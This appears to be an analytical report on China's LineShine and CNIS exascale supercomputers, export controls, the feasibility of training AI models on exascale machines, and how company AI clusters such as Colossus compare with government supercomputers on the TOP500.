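### CNIS and the China Telecom system

LineShine is not the only new Chinese exascale machine. Zhou and colleagues also used the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, or CNIS, which has never appeared on the TOP500. It has 5,632 nodes, each with two CPUs and eight accelerators. Its theoretical peak follows from the speed of each accelerator:

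- FP64: 45,056 accelerators × 32.7 trillion ≈ 1.47 exaflops
- FP16: 45,056 accelerators × 470 trillion ≈ 21.2 exaflops

CNIS therefore has about half of LineShine's peak in FP64 but almost twice its peak in FP16. CNIS would have to reach 68% of its FP64 peak to pass an exaflop on HPL. That is plausible, but nobody has published a score.

Zhou and colleagues name neither the owner nor the manufacturers. Their description of the CPUs fits the x86 designs of Intel, AMD and Hygon, and the accelerators run software compatible with AMD's. Both details point to Hygon, AMD's former partner, which also makes accelerators. If that is right, the technology behind Sugon's delayed exascale project eventually produced an exascale machine. Each accelerator is more than twice as fast as Sugon had planned in 2018.

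People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) describes LineShine's memory as "homegrown". The CNIS accelerators have 64 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, or about 36 gigabytes for each terabyte per second. The LX2 has only 8 gigabytes for each terabyte per second, so the two machines seem to use quite different memory products. This is compatible with a new Chinese manufacturer having made LineShine's memory, but doesn't prove it.

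In November, China Telecom, a state-owned telephone and cloud company, added a smaller system, CTyun HPC, to the public list. It combines Hygon CPUs with accelerators from MetaX, a Shanghai company. According to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), no machine with Hygon processors had joined the list since November 2018.

### Why China submitted LineShine

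China's general withdrawal from the list continued despite these two entries. China had 30 systems on it in June, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Only 27 new systems joined the list in November, each displacing an old one. If the two counts are comparable, at least 13 of the displaced systems were Chinese. OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and CNIS are still missing from the list.

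The Chinese government has not publicly explained why it made an exception for LineShine. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, says he was surprised that China "submitted it and want recognition for it", but not by the machine's speed. Experts told Reuters that China probably wanted credit for its chip design.

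Chinese accounts support this explanation. People's Daily says that in the 1980s, foreign staff kept imported computers in locked glass rooms and checked all the data that Chinese users processed. The newspaper presents LineShine as a complete system that depends on no foreign supplier. CNIS would fit this account less well because its software environment imitates AMD's. It also could not have taken first place.

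LineShine was also likely to stay at the top for longer than OceanLight would have in 2021, when Frontier was due within months. It led El Capitan by a wide margin, and no faster machine appeared in November. The Shenzhen government and Sun Yat-sen University had their own reasons to want publicity, and both promoted the result.

Fear of new sanctions, the usual explanation for China's earlier silence, had probably weakened. The Shenzhen centre was already on the Entity List, and the 2022 rule applied to any large Chinese supercomputer, whether or not its owners published a score. But China's chip factories were still vulnerable. In July, a month after LineShine's debut, members of Congress moved to tighten controls on the foreign equipment those factories use. There is no sign that LineShine prompted this, but the risk of such controls would have been a good argument for keeping quiet.

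Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, suspects a political motive. He told Reuters that China hoped "to convince the world export controls are useless". China could also have wanted recognition, since a machine built without American chips serves both purposes.

### Did the export controls fail?

Jon Peddie Research writes that LineShine "proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC ambitions". *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry analyst who argues that domestic processors offer an alternative to machines that depend on GPUs, and that this has implications for AI as well.

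The narrower claim is correct. The 2022 rule was partly a response to China's exascale programme, and LineShine's theoretical peak is 27 times the rule's FP64 threshold. Even if LineShine's chips come from a less advanced factory than El Capitan's, the extra electricity cost is small. LineShine's additional 6 megawatts would cost about $6 million a year at the rate of $1 million per megawatt estimated for the 2008 power target.

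The controls may still have caused a delay. The Shenzhen centre expected a two-exaflop machine in 2022 but did not get one until 2026, after Sugon had lost access to new AMD designs. Work on LineShine began the year after the 2022 rule, so the restrictions may also have encouraged the all-Chinese design. No one can know how soon the centre would have had a machine this large if it could have bought American GPUs.

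In response to the broader claim, Goodrich says China wants people to "ignore the details". Reuters adds that LineShine contains no advanced AI chips, probably because China can't freely buy the equipment to make them. TechRadar's *China’s Lineshine ‘came out of nowhere’* similarly argues that China used CPUs because it was weak in GPUs and had no other option.

The LX2 is slow for AI. It performs 241 trillion FP16 operations per second, about a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and uses roughly the same power, 700 watts. But Dongarra's figures imply 960 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each processor, which gives a total processing performance of 7,680. The main American export threshold is 4,800, so an American company would need a licence to sell such a chip to China.

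CNIS also makes it hard to argue that China had no alternative to CPUs, because it has 45,056 accelerators, each almost twice as fast as an LX2 in FP16. LineShine's designers therefore chose CPUs at least partly because they wanted a machine that suits scientific programs, although nobody outside the project knows where the CNIS accelerators were made or whether the factory could have produced more.

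The number of chips available matters more to AI companies than whether their country has one fast machine. LineShine's HPL run used 45,360 processors. Huawei alone made roughly 300,000 of its main Ascend AI chips in 2025, judging by Bloomberg's report, and Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. A government can reserve enough factory capacity for one national supercomputer while the country's AI companies remain short of chips.

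## What happens when AI models are trained on exascale machines

LineShine leads the TOP500 because of its speed in FP64, a precision that AI training hardly uses. Scientists have nevertheless trained AI models on American and Chinese exascale machines. The results depend on a machine's speed in low-precision arithmetic, as well as its memory, network and software.

### The work in a training step

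A neural network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable weights, also called parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the program runs a batch of text through the layers and measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error. This gives one correction per weight, called a gradient, which the program's optimiser uses to adjust the weight.

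On the way forward, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, which gives a simple rule:

- operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Nearly all of them are part of matrix multiplications, because the program handles many tokens at once. 16-bit numbers are accurate enough for most of this work.

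Training also takes up a lot of memory. With Adam, the most common optimiser, each weight typically needs 16 bytes: two for the weight in 16-bit form, two for its gradient, four for a more accurate copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages of past gradients. A trillion weights need 16 terabytes, which would fill the HBM of 125 El Capitan processors or 500 of LineShine's. The program also has to store each layer's outputs until the backward pass uses them.

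### Dividing a model among processors

Suppose a model has four layers, each with an 8 × 8 table of weights, for a total of 256 weights. Four processors train it on a batch of 16 examples, each a list of eight numbers.

With data parallelism, every processor holds all 256 weights and works on four of the examples. The processors then average their gradients, so every copy of the model changes in the same way. They need to communicate only once per step. But a batch of 16 examples can't occupy more than 16 processors, and a much larger batch can make training less effective. Each processor also needs enough memory for the whole model, unless the program stores the weights in pieces and fetches them as needed.

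With tensor parallelism, each processor holds two of the eight columns in every table and calculates two of a layer's eight outputs. This saves memory, but all four processors have to combine their results after each layer before the next can start. According to *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025), this communication in practice limits the method to processors in the same node.

With pipeline parallelism, each processor holds one complete layer and passes its eight outputs to the next processor. Little data moves, but the later processors wait at the start and the earlier ones wait at the end. If the examples go through one at a time, the forward pass takes 19 turns and each processor works for 16 of them, so it is idle 16% of the time. With only four examples, each processor would be idle for three of the seven turns, or 43% of the time.

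Large training runs usually combine these methods. A program might divide each layer among the processors in a node, spread the layers over several nodes, and run many copies of that arrangement on different data.

### What a simulation machine offers

Nodes must exchange results constantly in both simulations and AI training, so a scientific machine's expensive network is also useful for AI. LineShine and CNIS, the Chinese exascale machine with accelerators, each provide 1.6 terabits per second per node, according to Zhou and colleagues. A LineShine node splits this between two processors, giving each 100 gigabytes per second, while a CNIS node splits it among eight accelerators, giving each 25 gigabytes per second.

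LineShine's network has less capacity over long distances. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, puts the reduction between the nodes and the top of the network at a factor of about 7.7. Data parallelism can tolerate this because nearby nodes can add up their gradients before sending anything farther. Methods in which any processor may need to send data to any other will lose more performance.

The worst fit is in the arithmetic. A machine for simulation devotes much of its silicon to FP64 units, which contribute little to training. Each LineShine processor, the LX2, is four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64. Nvidia has been moving its chips the other way, as figures from Dongarra (2026), in *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*, show:

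| Nvidia GPU | FP64 peak (trillion operations per second) | FP16 peak (trillion operations per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| B200 | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

### The mixed-precision benchmark

HPL-MxP, the version of HPL that does most of its work in low precision, gives a first indication of how machines compare at 16 bits. TOP500 lists these results for June 2026:

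| Machine | HPL (exaflops) | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |

LineShine narrowly came fourth. Dongarra gives its score as 7.9227 exaflops, compared with 7.9221 for Germany's JUPITER Booster, which is less than half as fast as LineShine on HPL.

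The gain is small because the LX2's peak speed in FP16 is only four times its peak in FP64. A program that uses the processor equally well in both precisions can therefore gain at most a factor of four, and LineShine achieved 90% of that. Its score is 72% of its FP16 peak, compared with about 38% for El Capitan, so LineShine used its low-precision hardware well but has relatively little of it.

Aurora's 11.5-fold gain is partly due to a low baseline, because its GPUs can use their matrix units for HPL-MxP but not for HPL. The Japanese company SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses B200 GPUs, has the largest gain on the list, 24.4-fold.

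HPL-MxP is only a rough guide to AI training. It works on a single enormous matrix, which makes it easy to keep the processors busy, while a training program multiplies many smaller matrices, stores the results of every layer and combines gradients at every step. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a machine's software runs AI programs well. The largest training experiments on these machines have reached about 12% to 88% of the HPL-MxP scores, although some used only part of a machine or needed higher precision.

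### Language models on OceanLight and Frontier

*BaGuaLu* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the first attempt to train a language model on an entire exascale machine, China's OceanLight. The team ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on 96,000 nodes at just over one exaflop in mixed precision, and showed that the machine could hold a model with 174 trillion parameters.

Those sizes are less extraordinary than they sound, because the model was a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so its parameter count can grow much faster than the amount of arithmetic. The team mainly reported speed and capacity, not the quality of a finished model. An exaflop was about a fifth of both the 16-bit peak of the nodes they used and the machine's later HPL-MxP score.

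In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) at Oak Ridge tested models of three sizes. They reached 38% of the GPUs' peak throughput with 22 billion parameters, 36% with 175 billion and 32% with a trillion. The largest test used 3,072 GPU chips, about 4% of Frontier's total, and combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism.

These were also speed tests. At the measured rate of about 0.19 exaflops, training the trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would have taken 20 years. It would have taken about 300 days on all of Frontier's original 9,408 nodes if each chip had worked as efficiently as in the small test.

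Later results suggest that it would not. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2024) reports training language models on 32,768 of Frontier's GPU chips at 1.38 exaflops, or 22% of peak. At that efficiency, the full machine would need well over a year.

Researchers have trained complete language models on government machines, but these models were much smaller than the trillion-parameter model. Geiping and colleagues (2025) used Frontier to train a model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. A Swiss group trained Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a machine that reaches less than half an exaflop on HPL. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a nineteenth of what the trillion-parameter model would need.

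### A weather model on Aurora

The fastest of these experiments ran on Aurora, where Hatanpää and colleagues trained the AERIS weather models, which have 1.3 to 80 billion parameters. Using 10,080 nodes, or 60,480 GPUs, they sustained 10.21 exaflops, 88% of Aurora's HPL-MxP score. They did the large matrix multiplications in BF16 and kept the stored weights and gradients in FP32. Intel advertises up to 839 trillion BF16 operations per second for this GPU, so the training run reached at least a fifth of the GPUs' combined peak.

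Weather data suit a large machine better than text does in that a single training example contains enough work for many nodes. A global map at AERIS's quarter-degree resolution has about a million points. AERIS divides the map into windows of 60 × 60 points and compares each point only with others in its window. The windows shift between layers so that information can spread across the globe.

Because the calculations in different windows are independent, the team could give them to different nodes. This doesn't require a larger batch, and each node loads only its own part of the map. The program kept 95.5% of its efficiency when the team enlarged the workload along with the machine, and 81.6% when the workload stayed fixed.

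AERIS also made better forecasts than the main European ensemble system, which solves physical equations many times from slightly different starting conditions, and it stayed stable in simulations of up to 90 days. An earlier weather and climate model, ORBIT, had reached 113 billion parameters on Frontier, but its top speed was 1.6 exaflops.

AERIS also ran at 0.54 exaflops on 1,008 nodes of LUMI, in Finland, which has the same type of GPU as Frontier. That is about 35% of those GPUs' 16-bit peak. A program can evidently use a larger share of a smaller machine's peak than of a larger one's, although differences between Intel's and AMD's GPUs also affect this comparison.

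### Atomic forces on CNIS and LineShine

Zhou and colleagues offer the best comparison between CPUs and accelerators, because they ran the same training program on LineShine and CNIS. Their model predicts the forces between atoms in molecules, crystals and catalysts. Chemists can calculate these forces from quantum mechanics, but this is slow, so a trained model can replace the calculation in long simulations. The training data covered 473 million arrangements of atoms.

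This work differs from language-model training in two ways. The model predicts the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom depends on how that energy changes as the atom moves. The program must differentiate once to find the forces and again to learn from errors in them, which roughly doubles the work and memory. Training also needs FP32 to keep later simulations accurate, so it can't use either machine's much higher 16-bit peak speed for its main arithmetic.

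| | CNIS | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Processors used | 45,056 accelerators | 40,960 CPUs |
| FP32 speed, 2.47 billion parameters | 0.75 exaflops | 0.86 exaflops |
| Share of FP32 peak | 25% | 18% |
| FP32 speed, 11.5 billion parameters | 1.05 exaflops | 1.20 exaflops |
| Share of FP32 peak | 36% | 24% |
| Speed including start-up, 11.5 billion parameters | 0.76 exaflops | 1.03 exaflops |

LineShine was faster, even though CNIS used more processors. Each LX2 in LineShine contributed 29 trillion operations per second, compared with 23 trillion for each accelerator in CNIS. The LX2's higher FP32 peak, 121 trillion against 66 trillion, more than made up for its lower efficiency.

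LineShine, the CPU machine, needed more work. On an eighth of each system, the team's changes made the program about three times as fast on CNIS and four to five times as fast on LineShine. Standard AI software made poor use of the LX2's small HBM. It also did not let CPUs communicate in the background while they calculated, as GPUs do. The team reserved five cores in every group of 38 for communication and one for the operating system, leaving 32 for the model.

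The speeds give little indication of how well the two larger models would learn. The team ran those models for only 1,000 steps. It fully trained only a smaller one, with 1.09 billion parameters, which matched or beat leading models on several tests. In a trial with 1% of the data, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 increased the final error in energy by less than 10%, but the LineShine runs used batches of up to about 15,000.

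Large batches produced most of the speed. When the team kept the batch size fixed and used eight times as many nodes, training became only about four times as fast on either machine, because each processor had too little work and combining gradients took a larger share of the time.

### How long a leading language model would take

The largest language models need far more computing than any of these experiments. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is a reasonable example, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about that much for Grok 4 in 2025. For LineShine, the calculation is:

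- 22,680 nodes × 482.4 trillion FP16 operations per second ≈ 10.9 × 10^18
- 35% of that ≈ 3.83 × 10^18 operations per second
- 5 × 10^26 ÷ 3.83 × 10^18 ≈ 131 million seconds, or 1,511 days

The same method gives the other figures in the table. The peak for CNIS comes from Zhou and colleagues. El Capitan's peak assumes 44,544 processors, each running at the 981 trillion operations per second that AMD lists. The cluster's peak assumes 989 trillion per H100, which has the same processor as the H200.

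| System | FP16 peak (exaflops) | Speed at 35% (exaflops) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 10.9 | 3.8 | 1,511 days (4.1 years) |
| CNIS | 21.2 | 7.4 | 781 days (2.1 years) |
| El Capitan | 43.7 | 15.3 | 379 days |
| 200,000 H100s | 197.8 | 69.2 | 84 days |

The calculation assumes that one model uses the whole machine, that failures cause no delays, and that all the arithmetic is 16-bit. It also assumes that the batch is large enough to keep every processor busy and that all four systems reach 35% of their peak.

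Assuming 35% efficiency for both systems probably favours LineShine. If it managed only the 24% that Zhou's team reached in FP32, the run would take about six years. The H100 cluster might also fall short of 35%, since efficiency on Frontier dropped to 22% at a much smaller scale, but even at 22% it would finish in 133 days. It could also be faster than the table shows, because an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which companies increasingly use for part of their training.

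LineShine's support for 8-bit arithmetic is uncertain. Dongarra lists a speed for 8-bit integers, while Lockwood writes that the machine has no 8-bit support. Both may be right if Lockwood means 8-bit floating-point numbers, the kind that AI training normally uses.

None of the national machines is practical for training such a model. El Capitan comes closest, but the training would displace its nuclear weapons work for more than a year. LineShine would take four times as long, although it has the highest HPL score of the three.

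### Can CPUs replace GPUs?

Dongarra and two other leading supercomputing specialists, the Swiss-based computer scientist Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka, who heads the Japanese centre that runs Fugaku, argue in *Do We Still Need GPUs?* (2026) that GPUs may be less necessary than they appear from these numbers. They favour a general-purpose CPU with built-in matrix units, fed by HBM in the same package and a larger pool of ordinary memory, as Matsuoka summarises in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). LineShine follows this design closely.

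The argument for CPUs with matrix units is strongest for scientific work that mixes simulation with AI, because both kinds of program can use the same processors and memory. Dongarra describes a 22.6-hour search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds on 20,480 LineShine nodes. An AI program proposed compounds that chemists could make, and slower physical simulations periodically checked its predictions. Tom's Hardware adds that CPUs handle irregular programs well and can give AI models a larger pool of memory.

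Zhou's results support this view for AI in science, at least where a model needs FP32. The LX2 outperformed a specialised accelerator in that test, and its FP32 peak is higher than the H100's 67 trillion operations per second.

CPUs can also compete at running trained language models for users, because memory speed then often matters more than arithmetic speed. An LX2 reads its HBM at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. However, the LX2 has less HBM. Matsuoka gives the example of a large open model whose weights take up 750 gigabytes, which would require the HBM of about ten H100s or 24 LX2s.

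LineShine's LX2 processors are much less suited than H100s to training large language models. Matching the peak 16-bit performance of 200,000 H100s would take about 820,000 LX2s, as many as in 18 LineShines. Each LX2 or H100 uses roughly 700 watts, so the LX2s would draw about 570 megawatts and the H100s 140, not counting memory, networks or cooling.

The machines' energy use for the whole training run differs by a smaller but still large margin. LineShine would use about 1,530 gigawatt-hours over 1,511 days if it drew as much power as it does on HPL. Matsuoka estimates that a company cluster with over 200,000 accelerators draws roughly 300 megawatts, which would come to about 600 gigawatt-hours over 84 days. El Capitan would use only about 270 gigawatt-hours. The figures for the two government machines, LineShine and El Capitan, leave out most of the cooling.

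Matsuoka accepts that LineShine is "a few years behind" on measures relevant to AI, and claims only that it proves the CPU approach is possible on a national scale. The LX2's modest 16-bit speed is partly a design choice, and a future CPU could have stronger low-precision units. But Lockwood suspects that the LX2's approach uses more energy per operation than a GPU's. Each core has its own small matrix unit, which suits small or oddly shaped matrices better than the huge ones in language models. Earlier CPUs also had matrix units. Allen and colleagues note that Aurora's CPUs have them for AI software, yet its designers still put six GPUs in every node.

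GPUs may also take over more of the scientific work that favours CPUs today. *Ozaki schemes* use the fast low-precision units that chip designers added for AI to multiply FP64 matrices, building an accurate multiplication out of several less accurate ones. Long multiplication can be split up in a similar way. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, one can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, multiply each part of the first number by each part of the second, and add the four products with the right number of zeros.

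*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that a related method using 8-bit floating-point numbers could handle many kinds of double-precision science. When a program spends most of its time waiting for memory, a GPU has enough spare 8-bit capacity to do the extra multiplications in almost no additional time. Converting the numbers into a suitable form does take time, however, and the paper treats this overhead as the main open question. If the conversion proves fast, Nvidia's cuts to FP64 hardware will matter less to scientists, and the case for a separate kind of processor for simulation will weaken.

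## Company AI clusters and government supercomputers compared

In 2019 the most powerful known computer for AI was Summit, which the US government owned. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by xAI, an AI company that has since become part of SpaceX. Colossus has never run HPL for the TOP500, and neither have most of the large company clusters, so the list shows almost none of this shift from government to company ownership.

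*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to survey AI supercomputers. The researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from over 20,000 web pages, and the researchers checked the roughly 2,500 candidates by hand. They also included machines from the TOP500, working out the number of GPUs from the listed cores. About 500 systems from 2019 onwards met the criteria, which were that a system stand on one campus, use chips suited to training AI and have at least 1% of the speed of the fastest such system then running.

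### How companies took the lead

The table shows which system led the dataset at different times. The power figures are estimates of peak demand, including cooling, so they are higher than the figures TOP500 lists, which are measured during an HPL run.

| Date | Leading system | Owner | AI chips | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 28,000 | 3.5 | 13 MW | $200 million |
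| June 2021 | OceanLight | Chinese government | 108,000 | 6.0 | – | – |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 14.4 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | 24.3 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 198 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Across the ten fastest systems at any time, 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. About half of this growth came from using more chips and half from using faster ones. Cost and power both roughly doubled each year. The leading HPL score grew much more slowly, rising 18-fold in the eight years from Summit's debut to LineShine's, or about 1.4-fold a year.

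Companies owned less than 40% of the computing in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The leading government machines became 1.9 times as fast each year, but the leading company machines became 2.7 times as fast. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to money. Companies could justify spending billions of dollars on one cluster once products such as chatbots had shown that AI could earn revenue. The most expensive government machines cost $600 million. A company also needs many clusters to serve its users, while a laboratory usually needs only one or two.

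Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of June 2026 would match 500,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, using 300,000 chips and 600 megawatts. The projection was too low. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that xAI's second Memphis site had 440,000 GPUs that month, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, and needed 946 megawatts, excluding cooling.

### What the dataset leaves out

The researchers estimate that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing. It includes 43% of Meta's reported H100s but none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself. Since governments publish more about their machines than companies do, the dataset probably understates the shift to private ownership.

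The national shares are less certain. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the 16-bit computing in the dataset and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. China's share appeared to rise to 40% in early 2022 and then fall, but the researchers could not tell whether this was real, because the dataset's coverage is so low that one large system can noticeably change the shares. The ratio also depends on precision. If each chip is rated at its fastest low-precision speed, the American systems equal 850,000 H100s and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

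All these speeds are theoretical peaks, so they don't account for slowdowns from a poor network or immature software. The shares are based on where the machines are, though companies in other countries may be renting them.

### Comparing Colossus with El Capitan

Without an HPL score, the simplest way to compare Colossus with a laboratory's machine is to multiply the number of chips by the speed that the manufacturer publishes. At 16 bits, this gives 198 exaflops for Colossus and 43.7 for El Capitan, the same peaks as in the estimate of training times. El Capitan therefore has 22% of the speed of Colossus, the figure that Pilz and colleagues give. In FP64, Nvidia lists 67 trillion operations per second for the H100 and AMD lists 123 trillion for El Capitan's MI300A, both using the chips' matrix units:

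- Colossus: 200,000 × 67 trillion ≈ 13.4 exaflops
- El Capitan: 44,544 × 123 trillion ≈ 5.5 exaflops

El Capitan's official Rpeak is 2.8 exaflops because it counts the slower vector units. Whichever units are counted, Colossus is about 2.5 times as fast as El Capitan in FP64, compared with 4.5 times at 16 bits.

Microsoft's Eagle, a similar but smaller cluster, reached 0.56 exaflops on HPL, and that result can be used to estimate a score for Colossus. Eagle's 8-bit peak of 29 exaflops corresponds to about 14,700 H100s, so each GPU contributed about 38 trillion operations per second. At that rate Colossus would score 7.6 exaflops, more than three times LineShine's result. A run on nearly 14 times as many GPUs would lose some efficiency, but Colossus would still rank first with half that score.

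According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 2 contains 110,000 GB200s and at least 330,000 GB300s, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia rates the GB200 at about 40 trillion FP64 operations per second but the GB300 at only about 1.3 trillion, because its designers used the space on the chip for low-precision arithmetic instead.

| System | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Compared with El Capitan | FP64 peak (exaflops) | Compared with El Capitan |
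|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 43.7 | – | 5.5 | – |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 198 | 4.5 times | 13.4 | 2.5 times |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1,100 | 25 times | 4.8 | 0.9 times |

Colossus 2 is more than five times as fast as the first Colossus in 16-bit arithmetic, but little more than a third as fast in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). A company's computer can now be 25 times as fast as El Capitan for AI but slightly slower in FP64, which is used to rank the TOP500.

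### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. The table gives its figures for the five largest American sites at the end of November 2026, with Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia for comparison. Epoch rates chips by their 8-bit speed and converts the total into the equivalent number of H100s.

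| Site | Owner of the hardware | Power for computing (MW) | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
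| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

By the same measure at 16-bit precision, El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s and LineShine to about 11,000. Horinger has roughly seven times LineShine's capacity, so China's fastest AI computer is not its highest-ranked TOP500 system either.

The estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site also isn't necessarily one computer. Its owner may divide it among several customers, as SpaceX does with Colossus 2, or use most of it to run finished models.

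### Why Horinger is so much smaller

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) explain how Epoch reached its estimate. They identified the rooftop cooling units and calculated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can use. They excluded one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. In the other zones, blurred fan blades and water vapour showed that three buildings were running. From Huawei's chip sales at the time, they estimated that these buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips.

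The result is 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This was 7% of Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 when the analysis appeared. Epoch has since raised that estimate, so the share is now between 5% and 6%.

The American site's advantage of nearly 14 to 1 in that comparison came about equally from two sources:

- number of chips: 440,000 ÷ 113,000 ≈ 3.9
- average speed of a chip: 2.5 ÷ 0.72 H100 equivalents ≈ 3.5

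Huawei's chips are slower and less efficient than Nvidia's, which Cottier and Bye blame on American export controls. Electricity is a smaller obstacle because China has plenty of it, although Horinger gets only 40% as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2. China is much closer to the United States in buildings and power than in AI chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that Chinese data centres of all kinds have a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts for American ones.

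Horinger alone is weak evidence about China as a whole, and it may not be the country's largest site. Cottier and Bye think two others could match or slightly exceed it. An earlier Epoch AI table put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100 equivalents, which would still be only 9% of Colossus 2.

The national gap also appears wide, judging by production figures. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In another analysis, Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

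### How much AI computing each country has

These production figures exaggerate the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies also use other chips and Nvidia sells to the whole world. Official Chinese data give a better starting point. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 exaflops at 16 bits in June 2025 and a forecast by the market research firm IDC of 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. The forecast equals about 1.05 million H100s. Epoch estimates that companies worldwide had bought the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by then, which would give China about 5% of the world total.

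That 5% share is probably too low. Epoch estimates that Huawei alone had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, and China also has many Nvidia GPUs. But Epoch's estimate may be too high, because Bloomberg's report on Huawei's production implied that the company made only about 300,000 of its main chip in 2025. China's share is most likely between 5% and the 15% that Pilz and colleagues found.

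Chinese companies use more AI computing than China contains because they also rent it from foreign data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented computing at about a million H100 equivalents in 2026, about as much as IDC expected the whole country to have at the end of 2025. The American rule on remote access that took effect in November targets this supply.

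RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China would soon match American models and that America's more important advantage was its total computing power. A country with less computing power can still train a few excellent models, but it will have a harder time running many experiments at once or serving hundreds of millions of users.

### Why so few new systems joined the TOP500

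In November 2026, 27 of the 500 systems on the list (5.4%) were new, which TOP500 calls a historic low. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the combined HPL speed of all 500 systems rose by only 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflops. The fastest new system, the South Korean research machine Hangang, entered in 12th place with 0.34 exaflops.

In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) gives the usual explanation that AI data centres are taking up new hardware. The list's organisers agree, and 翁 quotes them as saying growth has moved to "AI factories", and from machines built for the largest single problems to machines that handle a large volume of work.

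Far more chips are clearly going to company AI clusters than to the supercomputers on the TOP500 list. At Eagle's rate of 38 trillion operations per second per GPU, about 22,000 H100s would account for all the growth in the list's total speed since June. Colossus 2 gained at least 220,000 GPUs between April and June. About half a million H100s would match the combined HPL speed of the entire TOP500, and companies have bought the equivalent of 40 times as many.

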